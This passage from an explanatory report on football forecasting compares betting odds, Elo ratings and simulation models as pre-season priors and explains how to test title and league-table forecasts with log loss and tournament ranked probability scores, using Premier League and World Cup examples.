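| nfelo, NFL | Win totals | Yes |
| Paine, NFL | Three seasons' ratings, betting and prediction markets | Yes |

Sky Sports' *Liverpool top?* described and compared Opta's and Sky's Premier League models before the 2025–26 season. Both run 10,000 simulations on the same kinds of input but weight the inputs differently. They agreed on the top four, but Opta put Manchester United twelfth and Bournemouth ninth, while Sky put them fifth and fifteenth. These disagreements look bigger than they are, because small differences in strength can produce large differences in position in the middle of a table.

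A model that uses betting odds may not follow them closely. Before the 2024–25 season, the football site Goal compared Opta's title chances with William Hill's odds. Opta gave Manchester City 82.2% and Arsenal 12.2%. William Hill offered 2.20 on City and 2.625 on Arsenal, which imply 45% and 38% before removing the margin. A simulation that ignores uncertainty about team strength will exaggerate a favourite's lead, but that would have had little effect here because the odds put City only slightly ahead. Whatever weight Opta's model gave to betting odds, something else must have produced City's large lead.

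For 2026–27, Sky Sports combined past performance, transfers and odds in its forecast. Economics Observatory's *Scorecasting the Premier League* projects historical patterns into the new season and refers to Elo ratings, but its description doesn't mention odds. The last column gives prices on the exchange Kalshi from the day before the season, with the margin still included.

| Club | Sky | Economics Observatory | Kalshi |
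|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal | 50.6% | 22% | 45% |
| Manchester City | 27.5% | 60% | 21% |
| Liverpool | 10.2% | 15% | 13% |
| Manchester United | 7.3% | under 1% | 9% |
| Chelsea | 3.9% | 0.11% | 12% |
| Tottenham | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% |

Sky's figures are much closer to the market, as expected. City's long record kept their Elo rating high even though Pep Guardiola had just left. Chelsea had hired Xabi Alonso and paid £117 million for Morgan Rogers, and past results don't reflect either change. The two forecasts disagree just as much about relegation. Sky gave Nottingham Forest a 43% chance of going down and Sunderland 22%, while the Economics Observatory gave Forest 5% and Sunderland 61%. The models surely differ in other ways too, so the odds may not explain all of the disagreement.

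Silver Bulletin accounts for transfers, which past results leave out, without using a betting market. In recent seasons, its NFL ratings have started halfway between a team's final rating from the previous season and a rating of its current players. The player rating is the sum of projections for everyone on the roster, based on the last three seasons, age and, for younger players, draft position. A team that ended last season rated 6 points above average and whose current players are rated 2 points above average starts at 4. The site does compare its forecasts with the market. In October 2025, it found that its predicted total scores varied too little compared with bookmakers' lines, and it changed the formula.

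It is less clear whether FiveThirtyEight, where Silver Bulletin's founder Nate Silver built an earlier NFL model, used bookmakers' win totals. The version that Paine described in 2015 started from the previous year's ratings. *Is the Football Power Index a Good Bet?* names ESPN's use of betting odds in its pre-season ratings as a difference between ESPN's models and FiveThirtyEight's. This suggests that FiveThirtyEight left the odds out, but it isn't conclusive, because the site added a second model with a quarterback adjustment in 2019 and may have changed the starting ratings as well. The evidence doesn't support any particular weight for win totals, so forecasters should not cite FiveThirtyEight to justify one.

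Other NFL forecasters do use the market. *2025 NFL Power Ratings and Projections* (Paine, 2026) starts with a prior that combines the previous three seasons' ratings with ratings inferred from betting and prediction markets, then blends in each season's results. nfelo derives its starting ratings from betting win totals. During the season, it also moves its forecasts towards the point spreads, using a method designed to preserve the information its own ratings add.

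### When to leave the market out

The most accurate forecast should include the betting odds, usually with most of the weight. Other aims require a rating calculated without the odds.

A model built on the odds is poorly suited to finding mistakes in the market. Its forecasts will mostly match the odds, and where they differ, mixing in the odds has already removed part of the difference. Wunderlich and Memmert make the same point about their rating, saying that nobody should expect steady betting profits from it. A model that contains the odds also can't serve as an independent test of whether they are efficient.

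A possible mistake in the odds doesn't always make a good bet. Suppose a model without odds gives a team a 30% title chance, the market's probability after removing the margin is 25%, and a bookmaker offers 3.70. If the model is right, a £1 bet returns £1.11 on average. But if past seasons show that the market should get 80% of the weight, the best estimate is 26%, and the bet returns 96p on average. The forecaster needs the independent model to notice the disagreement and the market to judge how much of it to believe. Silver Bulletin similarly warns that a gap between its NFL forecasts and the point spread may only reflect late news.

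Backtests of betting profits need the same care. Egidi and colleagues report high positive expected profits in all four leagues and at all seven bookmakers, even though their probabilities scored no better than the odds. Any model that disagrees enough with the odds will show an expected profit when that profit is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so only the money won or lost on real results is evidence of a mistake in the market.

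Seeding a draw is another case for leaving the odds out, because official rankings exist to reward success. In Spain in 2013–14, Levante finished tenth with 48 points but had the lowest average odds-based rating in the league, while Betis finished last with 25 points and had the eleventh-highest rating. A federation would struggle to justify ranking Levante below a team that had won 23 fewer points, even though the odds-based order may well be the better guide to future matches. Title odds would also be circular, because they depend on the draw that the seeding shapes. And since few people bet on outsiders, a modest sum could shift a small team's odds and therefore its place in the draw.

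## Testing the priors on real championships

A league has only one champion a year, so the usual test of a title forecast, whether its favourite won, would take centuries to show which of two good forecasters is better.

### Why naming the champion proves little

Suppose one forecaster gives the pre-season favourite a 30% chance every year, another gives it 25%, and 30% is right. When the favourite wins, the result was 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 times as probable under the better forecast. When it loses, the result was 0.70/0.75 = 0.93 times as probable. Multiplying these ratios over many seasons gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the results favour one forecaster. Adding their natural logarithms is easier, and the unit is then called a nat. The average gain per season is

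$$0.3\,\ln\frac{0.30}{0.25}+0.7\,\ln\frac{0.70}{0.75}=0.0547-0.0483=0.0064\ \text{nats}$$

A likelihood ratio of 20, which is fairly strong evidence, corresponds to ln 20 = 3.00 nats. At 0.0064 nats per season, reaching it would take about 470 seasons.

Luck can also hide the difference for a long time. The worse forecaster is ahead 42% of the time after 20 seasons, and still ahead about 11% of the time after 470. A larger error shows up sooner. If the second forecaster said 20% instead of 25%, about 106 seasons would be enough.

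A few seasons' champions are enough to identify a very poor forecast. The Independent's *Premier League Odds* (2025) lists the start-of-season odds on the five champions from 2020–21 to 2024–25. Manchester City won four times at odds that implied 56% to 62%, and Liverpool won once at 12.5%. After allowing for a 14% bookmaker margin each year, the odds have a total log score about 10 nats better than a forecast that gives all 20 clubs the same chance, a likelihood ratio of more than 20,000. However, five champions provide almost no evidence on whether odds forecast better than a good rating, which is the more useful comparison.

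### Getting more evidence from each season

Pooling leagues is the simplest improvement. Across the 22 European divisions in Jurman's study of league tables, 470 seasons would take about 21 years.

Scoring every match helps much more. In Wunderlich and Memmert's test, Elo ratings updated with odds beat ordinary Elo ratings by about 0.008 nats of log loss per match. Over the 380 matches of a Premier League season, that would add up to about 3.2 nats, enough for a likelihood ratio above 20. Goto and colleagues show that such a difference can also be expressed in money. If both forecasters offered odds without a margin, the less accurate one would pay out about 0.8% more per winning bet.

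One season could still mislead. In *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, the average of Elo and squad values beat Elo alone by 0.009 nats per match, with a standard error of 0.005 over 600 matches. This implies that the difference between the two forecasts varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.12 nats per match, or 2.4 nats over a 380-match season. At that level of variation, it would take two or three seasons for an advantage of 0.008 nats per match to reach two standard errors.

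Csurilla and Csató also tried to reduce the effect of luck by forecasting the difference in expected goals, a statistic that adds up the scoring chance of each shot. Compared with forecasting actual goals, this halved the standard error, from 0.032 to 0.016, but it also halved the average's advantage over Elo, from 0.052 to 0.026, so the evidence was no stronger.

Match scores can also fail to show the prior's effect if the forecaster updates the model every week, because results gradually replace the prior. To test the prior alone, the forecaster can freeze the August strengths for the whole season. A frozen forecast that overrates a club repeats the error in all 38 of its matches, so the 380 matches are not independent tests, and the standard error should come from the variation between seasons.

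### Scoring the whole final table

Ekstrøm, Van Eetvelde and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions*, extended the ranked probability score to a complete table. For each team *t* and each place *r*, their tournament RPS uses the forecast chance *X<sub>rt</sub>* that the team finishes in that place or better. It compares this chance with *O<sub>rt</sub>*, which is 1 if the team did so and 0 if it did not. With *T* teams and *R* possible places, the score is

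$$\text{TRPS}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R-1}(O_{rt}-X_{rt})^2$$

Lower is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Teams that go out in the same round of a knockout share a place.

The four-team knockout from the section on team strengths has three places: winner, losing finalist and semi-finalist. Teams A, B, C and D have strengths of 4, 2, 2 and 1, which give A a 53.3% chance of winning and an 80% chance of reaching the final. If B beats A in the final, A contributes 0.533² + 0.2² = 0.324 to the sum. B contributes 0.890, C 0.290 and D 0.044. The total is 1.549, and dividing it by 4 × 2 gives 0.194.

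| Forecast | A beats B in the final | B beats A in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that A wins and B is second | 0 | 0.250 |
| Strengths of 4, 2, 2 and 1 | 0.110 | 0.194 |
| Equal chances | 0.219 | 0.219 |

The certain forecast was right about both finalists, but if B wins, it scores worse than a forecast of equal chances. The forecast based on strengths scores better than equal chances whichever finalist wins.

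Log loss depends only on the probability a forecast gave to each team's actual finishing place. In one of Ekstrøm and colleagues' examples, a forecast gives each of four teams a 75% chance of one place and a 25% chance of the place next to it. Teams 1 and 2 then finish in each other's more likely place, and so do teams 3 and 4. The forecast has the same log loss as equal chances, although it correctly separated the top two from the bottom two. Its tournament RPS, where lower is better, is 0.188, against 0.208 for equal chances.

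Ekstrøm and colleagues simulated 10,000 competitions of each type. The table shows average scores when log-strengths have a standard deviation of 1. The last column is for a forecaster who knows the true order of the teams and is certain they will finish in that order.

| Competition | True strengths | Equal chances | Certain of the true order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, 16 teams | 0.111 | 0.15 | 0.188 |
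| Knockout, 32 teams | 0.089 | 0.13 | 0.165 |
| League, home and away, 16 teams | 0.064 | 0.18 | 0.094 |

In the knockouts, a forecaster who knew the right order and treated it as certain did worse than one who didn't know it. Forecasts based on the true strengths beat equal chances in 92% of the 16-team knockouts and almost every league season. Real football leagues probably have a smaller spread than 1, which would make the forecasts harder to tell apart. Two good forecasts also differ much less than a perfect forecast and one that gives every team an equal chance.

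They also scored forecasts for the 2018 World Cup:

| Forecast | Tournament RPS |
|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.120 |
| Elo ratings | 0.101 |
| Random forest by Groll and colleagues | 0.089 |
| Odds from a Danish bookmaker | 0.086 |
| Average of the odds and random forest forecasts | 0.085 |

The odds-based forecast had 28% less error than a forecast that gave every team an equal chance, and the Elo forecast had 16% less. The odds-based forecast scored best of any single forecast, even though it strongly favoured Germany, Brazil and Spain, who all did poorly. Scoring the forecasts only on the champion would not have shown that it was the best.

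Ekstrøm and colleagues suspect that Elo updates too slowly to reflect the current quality of national teams. But the Elo forecast used a Bradley–Terry model and the odds forecast used a model of goal differences, so the choice of Elo or odds as input may not explain the whole gap between the two forecasts. The ranking of the two best forecasts also depends on the scoring rule, because the random forest did slightly better than the odds on log loss.

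### Odds against Elo at Euro 2008

Leitner and colleagues compared betting odds, Elo ratings and the FIFA ranking on a single tournament, Euro 2008. They simulated the tournament with team strengths based on Elo and on the FIFA ranking to obtain each team's chance of winning the title. The odds already gave title chances, so the researchers used inverse simulation to derive team strengths from them. They could then compare all three sources on both team strengths and title chances.

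Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik (2008), in *Predicting the Winner of the EURO 2008*, used the odds of 45 bookmakers on all 16 teams. Their model treated each quote as the team's log-odds of winning plus an adjustment for the bookmaker. It gave Germany a 17.6% chance of winning and Spain 12.3%. Elo and the FIFA ranking both made Italy the favourite, while an earlier version of the odds model, reported in an abstract, gave Italy only 10.6%. Spain beat Germany in the final, and the odds outperformed both ratings.

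The result agrees with the 2018 World Cup, but it is weak evidence by itself. Equal chances would have given Spain a 6.25% probability of winning, so Spain's title favours the odds over equal chances by a ratio of only about two. The other teams' places add some evidence, though a 16-team tournament has only 31 matches.

The odds model also gave a Germany–Spain final a 20.5% chance, which is hard to reconcile with the title chances it gave the two teams. They were in separate halves of the draw, so their chances of reaching the final would have to multiply to 20.5%, for example 45% each. Germany would then win only 39% of the finals it reached and Spain 27%, which is implausibly low for two of the leading teams. The correct prediction of the final is therefore weak evidence for the model.

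### Odds against ratings over many matches

Larger samples also favor betting odds. Hvattum and Arntzen (2010) turned Elo ratings into match probabilities with an ordered logit model and found them considerably less accurate than market odds, although Nguyen and Tran cite their work as evidence that Elo can forecast football effectively. Wunderlich (2016), in *Analysis of the predictive qualities of betting odds and FIFA World Ranking*, cites studies in which odds also beat rankings in tennis and American football. Wunderlich adds that most rankings were not designed for prediction, so some of these comparisons test the odds against a weak benchmark.

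In Wunderlich and Memmert's later test, match odds beat ordinary Elo by about 0.016 in log loss per match, or roughly 6 nats over a Premier League season. This is strong evidence about match odds but only indirect evidence about title odds in August, which can't reflect the season's results and injuries. Elo ratings updated with odds from earlier matches also beat ordinary Elo, by a smaller margin, and that comparison is closer to a test of a pre-season prior.

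Recent work has not settled the question for title odds. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* tested forecasts based on six months of Elo history on the 2018 and 2022 World Cups. These forecasts beat ones based only on the current Elo difference, but Rezaei and Samadi left bookmakers' odds for future work. Halfway through the 2026 World Cup, worldcupdata's *How Do You Grade a Forecast?* compared several published forecasts with the betting market. Opta's probabilities matched the frequency of results best but were also the most cautious, and the market was among the hardest to beat. The sample was too small to show which forecast was best.

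### Two recent forecasts

Before the 2025–26 season, Opta's simulation gave Liverpool a 28.5% chance of winning the Premier League and Arsenal a 24.3% chance (Stadium Astro, *Opta supercomputer backs Liverpool for Premier League title*, 2025). Arsenal won with 85 points, seven more than Manchester City, and Liverpool finished fifth (Premier League, 2026).

Spain, the Innsbruck–Dortmund model's favourite, won the 2026 World Cup by beating Argentina 1–0 after extra time (FIFA, 2026). England and France, joint second in the forecast, came third and fourth, according to Brut's *Spain Win FIFA World Cup 2026 After Extra-Time Victory Over Argentina* (2026).

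NBC Sports' *Premier League betting odds for 2025-26 season* (2025) lists title odds from the bookmaker DraftKings. The inverses of these odds add up to 1.139, and those of the odds in Sports Illustrated's *Every Team’s Odds to Win the 2026 World Cup* (2026) add up to 1.229. The excess over 1 is the bookmaker's margin. The table gives probabilities with this margin removed by the power method. It also includes the forecast from *Premier League 2025/26 preview* (2025) by Goallytics, a small statistics site that made Arsenal the favourite.

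| Champion | Forecast | Champion's chance | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal | Equal chances | 5.0% | 3.00 |
| Arsenal | Opta | 24.3% | 1.41 |
| Arsenal | DraftKings odds | 27.9% | 1.28 |
| Arsenal | Goallytics | 34.4% | 1.07 |
| Spain | Equal chances | 2.1% | 3.87 |
| Spain | Innsbruck–Dortmund | 14.5% | 1.93 |
| Spain | Odds | 15.9% | 1.84 |

Opta and DraftKings both had Liverpool as favourite, but Liverpool did not win. Opta still gave the actual champion 4.9 times the probability it would have had if every team were equally likely to win. The Innsbruck–Dortmund model had the right favourite and gave it 7 times the equal-chances probability.

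The odds scored slightly better than the model in both competitions. Together, the two results favour the odds by a ratio of 1.26, which is very weak evidence. Removing the bookmakers' margin from the World Cup odds by proportional scaling would lower Spain's chance to 14.8% and eliminate most of the odds' lead in that competition.

The results differ for the rest of the Premier League table. The next table compares three pre-season orders with the final positions of 16 clubs, as the Premier League and Sky Sports reported them. Opta's order comes from the BBC. The odds order uses DraftKings' odds on a top-six finish, because its title odds were the same for many of the weaker clubs.

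| Pre-season order | Average error in places |
|---|---|
| Random order | 7.0 |
| Previous season's table, promoted clubs last | 4.1 |
| Odds on a top-six finish | 4.1 |
| Opta | 3.6 |

The odds were no better than last season's table here, and Opta was half a place better. Opta also did slightly better on relegation. For the six clubs whose relegation chances Stadium Astro reported, the average log loss was 0.92 for Opta, 0.98 for the odds and 1.03 for giving each club a 15% chance.

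A few clubs account for much of the difference in the order. Opta ranked Tottenham 14th and the odds ranked them 8th, but they finished 17th. Opta ranked Manchester United 12th and the odds ranked them 6th, but they finished 3rd. Both sources badly underrated Sunderland, who finished 7th. Opta gave them a 66% chance of relegation and the odds about 69%, so averaging the two would not have helped.

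Another season could easily reverse this order, but this one shows that a source can forecast the champion better than another source and the rest of the table worse. A test should therefore report accuracy on both.

World Cup match results also provide more evidence about a forecast's accuracy than the champion alone. The football site uanalyse's *World Cup 2026 predictions review* reports an average log loss of 0.903 for its forecasts of the 104 matches, against 1.099 for giving each result a one-third chance. The difference adds up to about 20 nats over the tournament. On Spain's title, the Innsbruck–Dortmund model scored only 1.9 nats better than a forecast that gave every team an equal chance.

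The Innsbruck–Dortmund group's record of picking winners is similarly uninformative. Zeileis (2026), in *Machine learning gives the U.S. a 1% chance of winning*, notes that the group correctly picked the United States at the 2019 Women's World Cup, but that its favourites did not win the 2022 men's or 2023 women's tournaments. If a model gives each favourite about a 15% chance, most of them should lose. A much higher success rate over many tournaments would mean that the probabilities were too low.

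### Errors that spoil a test

Odds taken after the season starts reflect some of the results that the forecaster is supposed to predict. During the 2025–26 season, Opta raised Arsenal's title chance to 66.35%, according to Sports Illustrated's *Supercomputer Predicts 2025–26 Premier League Table As Arsenal Punish Liverpool Slump*. Using that number as the pre-season forecast would cut Opta's log loss from 1.41 to 0.41. This false gain of 1 nat is as large as the total gap expected between the 30% and 25% forecasters over about 157 seasons.

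It is easy to mistake later odds for pre-season odds because some betting pages update their prices automatically. The Independent's page does this, so an article written in August can show October's odds. The forecaster needs a copy of the page saved before the first match.

Late odds can also make a source look less accurate than it was. After Spain drew their opening World Cup match 0–0 with Cape Verde, many bookmakers made France the favourite, according to Squawka's *World Cup 2026 winner odds* (2026). Anyone who used that week's odds would have underestimated how well the pre-tournament odds did.

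Revised ratings can leak results in less obvious ways. A rating site may change its formula and recalculate past ratings, or a researcher may choose *K* and home advantage using the same seasons that the test covers. In either case, the August rating depends on matches from later in the season. Saving the original ratings prevents the problem of recalculation, and the forecaster should choose all settings using only earlier seasons. TeamRankings' *Historical Tournament Backtests* similarly use only ratings available before each match.

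Results can also leak into a test through the choice of models. Ekstrøm and colleagues included a version of the random forest that Groll and colleagues revised after the 2018 World Cup, but labelled it as revised. It scored 0.090, slightly worse than the original. The site uanalyse had not saved a ratings-only forecast before the 2026 tournament, and it declined to build one for comparison once the results were known.

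Rezaei and Samadi report an unusually good RPS of about 0.127 and correct picks in around 68% of matches. The best forecasts Csurilla and Csató tested on European club matches had an RPS of about 0.194 and picked 57% to 58% correctly. World Cup matches may differ from club matches, and the studies may calculate RPS differently. But such a good score could also mean that later data leaked into the forecasts, so before crediting the method, a reader should check that every rating in the six-month histories predates the match it helps to forecast.

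**Margins left in the odds** unfairly improve the bookmaker's score. With the margin included, DraftKings' odds imply a 30.8% chance for Arsenal instead of 27.9%, which lowers the log loss by 0.10, more than two-thirds of the odds' lead over Opta. The score improves every season, whoever wins, because the inflated probabilities add up to more than 1. Compared with proportional scaling, leaving in a 13.9% margin lowers the log loss by ln 1.139 = 0.13 a year, about 20 times the 0.0064 gap between the two forecasters at the start of this section.
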